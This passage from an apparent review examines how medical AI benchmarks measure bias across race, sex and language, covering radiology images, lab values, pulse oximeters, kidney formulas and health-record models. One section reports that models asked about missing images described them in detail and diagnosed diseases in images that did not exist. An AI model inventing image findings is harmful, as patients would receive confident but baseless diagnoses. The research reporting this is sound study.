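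GPT-5 was right in 80.5% to 82.3% of cases with the written findings, depending on the label and prompt, and in 48.3% to 51.4% with the images. The other two models were right in 53% to 58% of cases with the findings and 24% to 29% with the images. The image version left out the expert's findings, so the models had to interpret the scans themselves, and they were much worse at that than at reasoning from the expert's interpretation.

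### Ten significant results out of 216

The researchers compared accuracy between each pair of four racial groups. With three models, two sexes, three prompts and two kinds of input, this made 216 comparisons. Ten had a p-value below 0.05, four with written findings and six with images. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and if race had no effect, chance alone would put about 10.8 below that threshold. They also compared men with women 72 times and found four significant differences, where chance would produce 3.6.

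The counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the models showed racial and sex biases, because models that ignored the labels would have produced about as many significant results. Horiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated bias, and explain that they left out the correction to avoid missing real differences in an exploratory study.

They also point out that accuracy was lower for Black patients in four of the ten significant comparisons, more than for any other group. But with ten comparisons and four groups, at least one group must have the lower accuracy in three or more. Two of the four also depend on the same low score, GPT-5's accuracy for Black women, which the study compared with the model's scores for white and Hispanic women.

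The clustering of the ten significant results is harder to dismiss as chance. Six of them, two from each of the three models, come from one of the 12 combinations of input, sex and prompt (images, women and the basic prompt). That combination has 18 comparisons, so chance would produce about one significant result.

Such a cluster is more likely than it looks because the comparisons overlap. If a model happens to score low for Black women, that one score can put them behind white, Hispanic and Asian women at once. A rough calculation that allows for this gives a chance of a bit under 1% that all three models would have two or more significant results in the same combination, for at least one of the 12 combinations. Even that understates the role of chance, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were known. Six significant results in one model or one racial group would have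 looked just as striking, and a fair calculation would count those possibilities too.

The details don't suggest a shared bias either. Scores were low for Black women with GPT-5 and for Asian women with Claude, but high for Hispanic women with Gemini. Hispanic women had the higher score in four of the six significant comparisons, which is not the usual pattern of disadvantage in American medicine. The smallest p-value was 0.02, so none of the six would remain significant after correction for even the 18 comparisons in that combination. None of the other 90 racial comparisons with images was significant.

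Horiuchi and colleagues did not test whether images changed the gaps, but the difference can be calculated from their accuracy figures. For each model, the table shows the largest gap in the suspicious combination beside the gap between the same two groups when the model had written findings.

| Model | Women compared | Gap with written findings | Gap with images | Difference in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
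| GPT-5 | White minus Black | −0.3 points | 2.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hispanic minus Asian | 1.8 points | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hispanic minus white | −0.5 points | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |

Claude's gap was nearly the same with both kinds of input, although it was significant only with images. With GPT-5 and Gemini, the gap appeared only with images. But judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference in gap between the two kinds of input has a margin of error of just over three points for GPT-5 and just over four for Gemini, so both results are consistent with no difference. The table includes these gaps because they were large, so a repeat of the study would probably find smaller ones.

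Of the 96 comparisons made with each prompt, ten were significant with one prompt, four with another and none with the chain-of-thought prompt. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias. However, chance alone would produce about five significant results per prompt, so there may have been no bias to reduce.

The study is more useful as a null result. No confidence interval for a racial gap extends beyond about seven percentage points, so a race label at the top of the history does not have a very large effect on these models' diagnoses. However, many of the cases were online before the models' training ended, so the models may have memorised some of the quiz answers and given them regardless of the label.

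As with the skin-type labels, a false label can contradict the image. And because the image stays the same when the label changes, the comparison can't reveal bias in how a model reads the image. If GPT-5 missed more disease on Black patients' scans, all eight versions of a Black patient's case would be affected equally, and there would be no gap between labels. The researchers acknowledge that a gap between labels may occasionally reflect good reasoning, since some diseases are more common in one group.

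### The same image in different languages

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about an image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Testers can translate the question and keep the image the same. If accuracy falls, the image can't be the reason, but the translation or the scoring might be.

In *Does Language Shift Break Medical Vision-Language Models?*, Yudhistira, Malik and Yudistira (2026) show that the scoring method can greatly change the measured gap between languages. They took VQA-RAD, an English set of 2,248 questions about 315 radiology images, translated the questions and answers into Indonesian, and tested seven open models. When an answer had to match the reference exactly, average accuracy was 45.1% in English and 19.8% in Indonesian. They then accepted synonyms from a short list, so that *ya*, *benar* and "yes" all counted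 as yes, and *paru* and *paru-paru* both counted as lung. Accuracy rose only to 45.3% in English but to 37.2% in Indonesian, which reduced the gap from 25.3 points to 8.1.

About two thirds of the original gap therefore came from the scoring. The remaining eight points may partly reflect correct answers that were marked wrong, since the list has only 14 groups of synonyms. A small translation model produced the Indonesian text, and no radiologist checked it.

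The scoring rule changed which model looked better. With exact matching in Indonesian, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B scored 16.0% and the much smaller InternVL3-2B scored 25.4%. When synonyms were accepted, Qwen3-VL-8B led by 40.3% to 29.8%.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The researchers collected 2,071 English questions from existing datasets, including VQA-RAD, and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Thai, Arabic and Bulgarian. They used Google Translate for the drafts and GPT-5.4 to correct the medical terms, and members of the research group with medical and linguistic training reviewed every item.

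Five models answered half of the questions, and the researchers kept the other half to develop a remedy. Average accuracy was highest in English, at 67.7%, and lowest in Arabic, at 62.2%. The effect of language also varied with the type of question. The span in the table is the difference between the best and worst of the eight languages, calculated before rounding.

| What the model has to do | Questions tested | English | Lowest language | Span |
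|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a finding (is the right vertebral artery normal?) | 366 | 74.4% | 68.7% (Japanese) | 5.7 points |
| Describe its attributes (is the mass surrounding the aorta?) | 118 | 69.2% | 61.0% (French) | 8.1 points |
| Compare two scans (has the base of the right lung improved?) | 268 | 59.3% | 54.1% (Arabic) | 5.2 points |
| Combine an image with a case history | 284 | 68.1% | 60.0% (Arabic) | 8.1 points |

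Comparing two scans was the hardest task but had the smallest gap between languages, so language does not necessarily matter most on the hardest tasks.

The larger gap between the best and worst languages on attribute questions is weak evidence, because there were only 118 of these questions. Suppose language had no real effect, but small differences in wording switched 15% of each model's answers between right and wrong from one language to another. By chance alone, the best and worst of eight languages would differ by about three points on the attribute questions and by about two on the 366 questions about spotting a finding. Chance or a few poor translations could explain why the lowest attribute score was in French, a language with plenty of training text.

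The span for combining images with case histories rests on more questions, and it depends heavily on the model:

| Model | English | Arabic | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 56.7% | 40.1% | 16.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.2% | 40.1% | 14.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 58.5% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 86.6% | 2.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 points |

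The two proprietary models lost little, as they did on *HealMed*'s text-only questions. The weaker models' losses may have nothing to do with images. The image questions can include a paragraph of symptoms and test results, so a model with poor Arabic could get them wrong even if it reads the images equally well in every language.

The questions were probably also translated twice. *WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 568 exam questions from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain, which Wang and colleagues list among their sources. The full benchmark also has 568 questions. If they all come from that collection, the Spanish version of a Spanish exam question was translated into English and then back into Spanish.

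Wang and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap without retraining the models. As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers that represents the input so far. The researchers recorded these numbers for the English and Arabic versions of the same question, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over the half of the questions they had set aside. They then adjusted the numbers for each new Arabic question,

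adjusted numbers = original numbers + 0.1 × average difference (English − Arabic),

and rescaled the result to its original size. The full method adds a second correction based on similar questions, such as those about the same part of the body.

Across the three open models, seven languages and four types of question, accuracy rose by 2.4 points on average and did not fall in any of the 84 combinations. The adjustment contains no information about the new patient's image, so the gain suggests that these models lose some accuracy when processing the language, even when they have extracted the information they need from the image. The gain could also have a simpler cause, such as correcting a tendency to answer "yes" too often in Arabic.

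### Chinese case histories

In a test on real hospital cases, models did worse in English than in Chinese. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadM-Bench, which contains 360 English teaching cases from a public website and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. For each case, ten models each listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

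Two radiologists gave each diagnosis up to three points for completeness. The researchers multiplied those points by a weight that fell in steps of 0.2, from 1.0 for first place to 0.2 for fifth, and used the highest result as the score for the case. A complete diagnosis in third place scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points, while a first-place diagnosis that names only the general type of disease scores 1.

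The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 translate the 360 Chinese histories into English and ran all ten models again. Every model's average score fell, by between 0.03 and 0.19 points, and the drop was significant for nine of them. OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.59 to 0.40. Google's MedGemma also fell by 0.19, even though its medical training was in English.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese input does not lower the models' performance. The experiment can't establish that because, as they acknowledge, the translation into English probably lost information. If translation lowered a model's score by 0.25 points and working in Chinese instead of English lowered it by 0.10, the model would still score 0.15 lower on the English version. The results better support the practical conclusion that translating these histories into English first, at least with this translator, would have made the diagnoses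 worse.

However, the experiment's language comparison appears to have used no images, so it provides little evidence about them and doesn't contradict the eight-language results. Before translation, o3 scored 0.59, which matches its score from the history alone rather than its score of 0.79 with images.

Comparing the benchmark's English and Chinese halves doesn't isolate the effect of language either. With images, o3 scored 1.14 on the English cases and 0.79 on the Chinese ones, while InternVL3-78B, a model from Shanghai, scored 0.48 on the English cases and 0.75 on the Chinese ones. But rare diseases made up 46% of the English cases and only 9% of the Chinese ones. The English cases had also been on the web for years, so some models may have been trained on them.

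For RadM-Bench, radiologists picked out the most informative slices of each scan. Adding these slices to the history improved every model's score. The eight models that could process the whole scan at the full frame rate did 5% to 31% worse with it than with the chosen slices. A bias test that uses hand-picked slices could therefore miss a problem that would arise in a clinic, such as a model being worse at finding the important slice in women's scans.

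### Answering without looking

A correct answer to a question about an image doesn't prove that the model used the image. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Poland's specialist exams for doctors. The question shows a CT scan of a head injury and asks which of five statements about it is false. Four describe an epidural haematoma, a bleed between the skull and the outer membrane of the brain, and the fifth describes a different kind of bleed. A model with textbook knowledge can pick the odd one out without the scan or even the question.

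To find out how often this happens, the researchers gave nine models 286 exam questions with images, then removed the image, the question text or both. They did not tell the models when an image was missing. With five options, guessing would get 20% right. They judged that 140 of the questions depended mainly on the image, while in the other 146 the text also mattered or was enough by itself.

| Model | Other questions, without image | Other questions, with image | Image-dependent, without image | Image-dependent, with image |
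|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (with reasoning) | 80.8% | 84.2% | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.7% | 76.0% | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5% | 74.0% | 36.4% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-Bielik 11B | 44.5% | 47.9% | 29.3% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.6 clearly used the images, which raised its accuracy by 19 percentage points on the 140 questions that depended on them. Qwen3.5 gained only seven points on those questions, or ten more correct answers. LLaVA-Bielik, a model adapted to Polish, gained nothing. Over all 286 questions, GPT-5.6 was right 79% of the time with the images and 68% without them.

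On the questions for which human candidates' answers were available, the candidates did equally well with images (70.1%) and without (69.8%). GPT-5.6 beat them on both types, but its lead was much smaller on image questions, where it scored 77.8%, than on text questions, where it scored 86.7%.

English benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and they tended to keep more on the medical benchmarks. One of these was VQA-RAD, which supplied all the Indonesian questions and many of those in the eight-language test.

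The models often described the missing image in detail. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images that didn't exist, it named a disease more often than it called the image normal or declined to diagnose it. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model could therefore tell them that a mole is a melanoma. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

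When a model neglects images, a test can hide bias in how it reads them. Suppose the text alone settles the model's answer to 80% of the questions, and only the other 20% depend on the image. If the model is ten points less accurate on women's images than on men's, the gap over the whole test is

0.2 × 10 points = 2 points.

Detecting a two-point gap takes about 25 times as many patients as detecting a ten-point one, so most tests would miss it. The model would appear fair because it rarely used the scans. If a clinic then used it for tasks that depend on images, such as screening X-rays with no history attached, women would face the full ten-point gap.

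If a model neglects the image, a race label could also influence it more, because the label is then a larger share of the information it uses. Horiuchi and colleagues suggest this as one reason their models might show more bias with images than with written findings. They did not run the cases with the history alone, so it's unclear how much of GPT-5's roughly 50% accuracy came from the images.

### Medical exams with images

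Several groups are turning national medical exams into tests for vision-language models. WorldMedQA-V has 568 questions, each with an image, in the original language and in an English translation that native-speaking clinicians checked. Matos, Chen and colleagues tested models on both versions with and without the images, so their results can be used to calculate how much an image helps in each language. If adding the image raised accuracy by ten points in English but only four in Hebrew, the model would be making less use of the image in Hebrew. The eight-language benchmark can't measure this difference because its models were always given the image.

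Choi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 models on *KorMedMCQA-V*, a set of 1,534 questions with 2,043 images from Korea's licensing exams for doctors. Gemini 3 Pro got 96.9% right, and the best open model, a version of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, got 83.7%. The best of the models built specifically for Korean scored 43.2%. That model's size can't fully explain its low score, because a Qwen3-VL model less than a third as large scored 65.9%.

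On average, accuracy fell from 57.0% for questions with one image to 50.3% for those with three or more. It also varied by image type, from 50.5% on fetal heartbeat traces to 59.0% on MRI scans. The questions are only in Korean, so these results can't show whether accuracy differs between languages.

*EuropeMedQA Study Protocol* (Causio, De Vita and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to collect exam questions from Italy, France, Spain and Portugal, with any accompanying images, and to compare each original with an English translation by GPT-4o mini. Two of the protocol's rules could distort comparisons between languages. Answers in the wrong format will be left out instead of counted as errors, which would inflate a model's score in Portuguese, for example, if it follows instructions badly in that language. Some French questions also have several correct answers, all of which the model must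 find, so a low score in French may only mean that the exam is harder.

### Patient group, language and image in one test

No published medical test appears to vary patient group, language and image together. In a review of medical vision-language models, Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, note that fairness research has so far studied images and text separately. They argue that biases from the two can combine and grow when a model learns to match images with text, and separate tests would miss that. The tests described here each cover part of the ground:

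| Test | Patient group | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horiuchi and colleagues | Race and sex labels | English | Images or written findings |
| Yudhistira and colleagues | Not varied | English and Indonesian | Always shown |
| Wang and colleagues | Not varied | Eight languages | Always shown |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues | Not varied | Chinese and translated English | Apparently absent from the language comparison |
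| Pokrywka and colleagues | Not varied | Polish | Shown or removed |
| Matos and colleagues | Not varied | Original language and English | Shown or removed |
| Choi and colleagues | Not varied | Korean | Always shown |

The closest thing to a combined test comes from outside medicine. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) reports tests of three multilingual models that match images with captions, much as CheXzero matches X-rays with reports. The researchers used about 11,000 photographs of faces, with equal numbers of men and women from each of seven racial groups, and a second set of 4,934. The captions, in ten languages, included phrases such as "photo of a trustworthy person". The researchers measured whether each model matched a caption more closely with some groups' faces than with others'. Because the test uses images of different people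 rather than race labels in a case history, it can detect bias that comes from the image itself.

Al Sahili and colleagues report that all three models had stronger gender bias than English-only models, and that bias was worse in languages with strongly gendered grammar, such as Spanish. Their figures don't reliably support either claim. For English captions about crime, the paper's text gives one model a gender bias score of 2.58, compared with 0.23 for an English-only model. But the paper's tables give the first model a score of 0.07, which would make it less biased than the English-only one.

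The score is also unstable. It is the difference between how closely two groups' faces match a caption, divided by the value for one of the groups. Values of 0.22 and 0.21 give a score of 0.05, while values of 0.02 and 0.01 give a score of 1, although both pairs differ by 0.01. A caption that matches everyone's face poorly can therefore produce a very large bias score, and a poor translation could easily create such a caption.

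## Laboratory results, vital signs and patient records

Before a creatinine value reaches a model, a doctor orders the test, a machine measures the creatinine in the blood, and software usually converts the result into an estimate of kidney function. Any of these steps can work less well for some patients, so the number may be biased before the model uses it. A counterfactual test can't find that bias, because it doesn't change the numbers.

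### Untested patients who count as healthy

To train a model that predicts serious infection, developers need old records and a label for each patient, infected or not. Reading every chart costs too much, so they often rely on test results. They label a patient with a positive blood culture "infected" and usually label a patient who never had a culture "not infected", as if the test had come back negative.

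In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients from each of two groups come to an emergency department, 100 in each group have a serious infection, and culture results are always correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 100 | 100 |
| Infected and tested, so labelled "infected" | 90 | 70 |
| Infected but untested, so labelled "not infected" | 10 | 30 |
| Infection rate according to the labels | 9% | 7% |

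A model that can tell the groups apart, from recorded race or from something correlated with it such as postal code, would learn to predict a lower risk for group B. If doctors followed its advice, they would take even fewer cultures from group B, and the next set of labels would be worse. The labels also distort the evaluation, because a model that correctly flagged the 30 untested patients in group B would be marked as having raised 30 false alarms.

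Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, separate two things that are easy to confuse. Disparate censorship is any difference in testing rates between groups, which may be reasonable if one group has a lower risk. Undertesting means that doctors test one group less often at the same risk,

P(test | risk *r*, group B) < P(test | risk *r*, group A),

for some range of *r*.

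Undertesting doesn't always create a gap between groups. If both groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same risk for any given symptoms, the model can't distinguish them, so missed infections lower its risk estimates equally for both. A gap can appear when one group tends to arrive sicker, or when the same symptoms mean different risks, as they may for heart attacks in women and men. Chang and colleagues prove that, in the first case, undertesting the lower-risk group leaves no gap in how well the model ranks patients. Undertesting the sicker group can create one. Their proof assumes perfect tests and doctors who test nearly everyone above some level of risk and few people below it, conditions that no real emergency department fully meets.

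### How much testing differs

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured testing rates at two American teaching hospitals. They paired white and Black emergency patients of the same age, sex, complaint and triage level. This gave 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Positive numbers in the table mean that white patients got the test more often.

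| Test | Boston | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Before matching, the gap in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 points, so differences in age, complaint and urgency account for most of it. The remaining gap is small in absolute terms, but such gaps are larger relative to how often a rare test is done. Black patients in Boston got about 8% fewer blood cultures and about 12% more troponin tests than matched white patients. If those differences carried over into the labels, a model for infections might underestimate risk in Black patients, and a model for heart attacks might underestimate it in white patients.

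Whether they do carry over can't be determined without the true diagnoses of untested patients, which nobody has. Doctors may have been ordering unnecessary cultures for white patients, in which case the extra results would mostly be negative and the labels would hardly change. Nurses might also have underrated the urgency of Black patients' conditions, which matching on triage level would hide, but the results were similar when the researchers didn't match on triage level.

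*Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) compared lactate testing by language as well as race and sex in 15,601 intensive care patients from the Boston hospital. Lactate tests help doctors judge how dangerous a case of sepsis is. Patients with limited English were about as likely as other patients to get a test on the first day (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.07). Black patients were slightly more likely to get one than white patients (1.19, interval 1.06 to 1.34). Women got about 6% fewer tests than men over their whole stay.

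The result on language is reassuring for this one test in very sick patients, whom doctors monitor closely whatever language they speak. But it is less certain than the interval suggests, because it is unclear how many untested patients the comparison included. The paper's table of patients shows no missing lactate values for the first day.

Missing tests affect a model's inputs as well as the outcomes it is trained to predict. Developers often fill a gap in the record with a normal value, assuming that a doctor who didn't order a test had no reason to worry. Abu Hussein and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 risk prediction tools based on patient records did not account for missing data.

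### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from hospital patients and found that the devices missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Healthcare Dive cites similar studies in describing the concern that the devices may miss low oxygen in people with darker skin.

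A model that applies the same rule to every patient can't correct for a biased oximeter. Suppose a model recommends admission when oxygen saturation is below 92%, and the oximeter reads two percentage points too high on dark skin. Two patients both have a true saturation of 91%. The model recommends admitting the light-skinned patient, whose reading is 91%, and sending home the dark-skinned patient, whose reading is 93%. Because it applied the same rule to both readings, it would pass any audit that treated the readings as the true saturations.

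Comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood samples would reveal the error, but only in patients whose doctors ordered a sample. If doctors rely on the oximeter to decide who needs one, patients with falsely high readings are the least likely to be included in the comparison.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet decided what manufacturers of pulse oximeters must show. Its *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft marked "not for implementation", and its recommendations are non-binding. It recommends clinical studies with more participants and includes charts of the Monk skin colour scale, whose ten shades describe colour more directly than the Fitzpatrick scale does. The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to meet the new criteria without major changes, and it intends to review their updated labels within about 30 days.

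The draft leaves out oximeters sold for general wellness, including many of those sold in pharmacies. A patient at home might type readings from these devices into a chatbot.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the final version was on the FDA's second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency publishes documents on that list if resources permit. Even with better devices, the training data would still contain old readings. MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital's public dataset and one of the most widely used for medical AI, covers patients from 2008 to 2019.

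### Race in a kidney formula

Laboratories seldom measure kidney function directly. They estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute (the glomerular filtration rate, or GFR) from creatinine, age and sex. An equation published in 2009 also used race. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it is

GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.45 mg/dL, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation estimates a glomerular filtration rate (GFR) of 52 mL/min/1.73 m² if he is white and about 60 (52 × 1.159) if he is Black. A GFR below 60 for three months or more is one of the standard criteria for chronic kidney disease, so the same blood result could lead to a diagnosis for the white man but not the Black man.

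The multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had, on average, better measured kidney function at the same creatinine. An average across a racial category is a poor guide to one person's kidneys, and a patient with one Black parent has no obvious place in the formula. A replacement published in 2021 dropped race and refitted the other terms:

GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

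It gives 55 for both men, so the Black man's estimate falls by five points and the white man's rises by three. The change affects drug doses as well as diagnosis, because doctors reduce many doses as kidney function declines. A lower estimate can protect a patient from an overdose or leave them with too little of a drug they need.

The switch could also mislead a model trained on records from before and after it. If the records store only the final estimate, Black patients' kidney function will seem to drop when the laboratory changes formula, and everyone else's will seem to improve slightly. A developer can avoid this by giving the model the creatinine value or by recalculating every estimate with one equation. Neither step helps if a language model then applies the old multiplier it learned in training. This is a real possibility, since older models repeated other race-based beliefs about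 medicine.

### Units, ranges and language

A fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more is a standard criterion for diabetes. Most of the world's laboratories would write that cutoff as 7.0 mmol/L, since one mmol/L of glucose is about 18 mg/dL.

Patients often leave out the unit when they give a measurement. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) reports that when a user told several versions of ChatGPT "My blood sugar is 25" and asked what to do, none confirmed the unit before judging the level to be extremely low or extremely high. A patient at 25 mg/dL needs sugar immediately, but a patient at 25 mmol/L (450 mg/dL) should avoid it.

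The language of a message can affect how a model reads a laboratory result. A patient in Shanghai who writes "25" in Chinese almost certainly means mmol/L, and a model could infer the unit from the language, unless someone had translated the message into English first. English doesn't indicate the unit, because Americans use mg/dL and the British use mmol/L. If a model assumes that a patient writing in English is in the United States, as Gemini apparently did in Wong's headache test, it could misread a message from Leeds. Asking for the unit would be safer than guessing.

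Number formats add to the problem. German and Spanish records commonly write 7,0 for 7.0, and 1.200 can mean twelve hundred.

Unit errors also occur in calculations. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts a creatinine of 134 µmol/L into a formula that requires mg/dL, without converting it to about 1.5. For a 60-year-old man, the 2021 equation gives a GFR of 52 with the right unit and 0.2 with the wrong one, which any doctor would question. Smaller errors are harder to notice. The same paper lists confusion between mmol/L and mEq/L, a unit that counts electric charge. The two are equal for potassium but differ by a factor of two for calcium.

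To interpret a measurement, a model also needs its reference range, the values considered normal. These ranges differ by sex and between laboratories, which use different machines and serve different populations. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 supply the units and ranges for an American and a Chinese hospital dataset. It supplied them for over 80% of the items, though some of its units differed from those in the data.

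Where the medical literature had no range either, the researchers used the middle half of the values in the dataset, so half of all readings counted as abnormal. This range is also based on hospital patients rather than healthy people, and it mostly reflects whichever group is largest.

### Language models given laboratory values

Few studies seem to directly test language models for bias in interpreting laboratory results. Two studies compare languages, and neither finds a large gap. Comparisons between patient groups on laboratory values alone are even harder to find.

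*Assessing the ability of ChatGPT 4.0 in generating check-up reports* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 89 sets of check-up results from a hospital in Shantou, China. ChatGPT translated the data into English and wrote a report in each language, and three doctors graded the reports on six criteria. For patients with few abnormal results, the Chinese reports scored significantly higher on three criteria. For patients with a moderate number, the English reports apparently scored higher on three. For patients with nine or more abnormal results, the Chinese reports scored higher on two.

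In total, eight of the 18 comparisons showed significant differences, more than chance would produce, but they don't consistently favour one language. The researchers also standardised all units and test names beforehand. This was sensible for judging the reports, but it removed errors that a patient's own message might cause.

The other study, *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026), gave four chatbots the medicines and GFR (a measure of kidney function) of 100 older patients in Germany and asked whether any dose should change. It used German and English versions of every prompt and repeated them all eight days later, for 1,600 answers. Overall scores barely changed between the two dates, which gives a rough baseline for judging whether a difference between languages is more than chance variation.

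Scores were up to 4.8% higher in English, or one point on the 21-point scale. That point may not have been for the right dose, because chatbots also earned points for good references and a reminder to consult a professional. Copilot had the same median score in both languages. English prompts did at least as well as German ones even though the answer key was a German dosing database, which might have been expected to favour German. However, the chatbots date from October 2024, and only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function, where a wrong dose does the most harm.

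Other studies come close to testing whether models treat patient groups differently, but don't test it. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025) poses 99 questions about how factors such as age, sex and smoking affect laboratory tests. A model might correctly answer that sex can change a result and still give women worse advice. *LLM-Based Support for Diabetes Diagnosis* (2025) gives GPT-5 invented glucose results close to the 126 mg/dL threshold, in an English prompt that names the American criteria. Repeating the same cases in mmol/L, in several languages and with the patient's sex or race varied would test for differences by unit, language and patient group together, with little extra work.

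### Does adding data types add bias?

Hospitals can also train models directly on their records. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared eight foundation models on MIMIC-IV, using data from each patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. They concluded that adding data types improved predictions "without introducing additional bias".

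The researchers reached that conclusion using a modular design. One model turned the vital signs into a list of numbers, another did the same for chest X-rays and a third for radiology reports. The researchers then joined the lists and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the patient would die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than three days. The table shows the best AUC for each combination.

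| Data used | Death in hospital | Long stay |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and demographic details | 0.878 | 0.841 |
| With X-rays | 0.880 | 0.843 |
| With radiology reports | 0.894 | 0.853 |
| With both | 0.892 | 0.850 |

"No additional bias" means only that adding X-rays and reports left the fairness measures roughly unchanged. The AUC still fell steadily with age in both tasks. It was also lower for Hispanic patients in predicting death and for Asian patients in predicting a long stay.

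The X-rays could hardly have changed those measures, because they raised the AUC by only 0.002. One reason for the small gain is that many patients had no X-ray. Images mattered much more among patients with every data type, so the benchmark is weak evidence about a clinic where everyone gets an X-ray. Yu and colleagues also report no formal test of whether the gaps changed.

The conclusion doesn't extend to models that receive all the data in one prompt. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini and two versions of LLaVA the X-rays, along with the reports and vital signs as text, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether the patient would die. Accuracy was similar for men and women but differed notably by race and age. Because the models always received all the data together, the results don't show whether a model given only the vital signs would have had smaller gaps.

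Part of the age gap may come from using accuracy as the measure. If 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones die, a model that predicts survival for everyone, without using any patient data, is 95% accurate for the young and 80% for the old, a 15-point gap. Miss rates for each group would be more useful, and so would laboratory results, which this benchmark leaves out.

*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested six foundation models that learn from the codes and measurements in patient records. The data covered more than six million patients from Columbia University's medical centre in New York and the MIMIC-IV dataset. It ranked the six models and the best conventional model on 14 prediction tasks by fairness across race, gender and how often patients used health care. The conventional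 model ranked 6.1 on average at Columbia and 6.3 on MIMIC-IV, where 7 is the least fair. All six foundation models averaged between 3 and 4.

This result is encouraging, and it held at both hospitals. But a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, so first and seventh place could be far apart or nearly tied. Jeanselme and colleagues add that many records lacked the details needed to assign patients to groups. Undertesting could also make any of these models look better than it is where the labels come from what doctors recorded.

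A hospital can't assume that the fairer model will work well if it was trained elsewhere. One trained at Stanford did worse at Columbia than both the same design trained locally and the conventional model. Columbia's records averaged 118.4 distinct events per patient per year, compared with 28.6 at Stanford.

### Weighting data types by fairness

A model could rely less on data types that produce more unequal errors. In *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system on this idea. It combines demographic details, structured data and doctors' notes from 33,721 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston dataset.

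FAME starts by measuring how far each group's error rate is from the overall rate:

disparity of group *s* = (error rate of *s* − overall error rate) / max(overall error rate, 1 − overall error rate).

It squares these values so that high and low error rates can't cancel out, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the number of groups. Averaging the result over age, ethnicity and insurance gives one disparity score, *D*, for each data type. After each round of training, the weight *w* of a data type changes to

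new *w* = old *w* + 0.5 × (largest *D* − its own *D*),

and FAME rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose all three start at one third, and the disparity scores are 4% for demographic details, 2% for structured data and 1% for notes. After one round, the weights are 32.5%, 33.5% and 34.0%. The shift is tiny, but it builds up over many rounds. FAME also penalises unequal errors in the final predictions, and learns a separate scaling for individual features within each data type.

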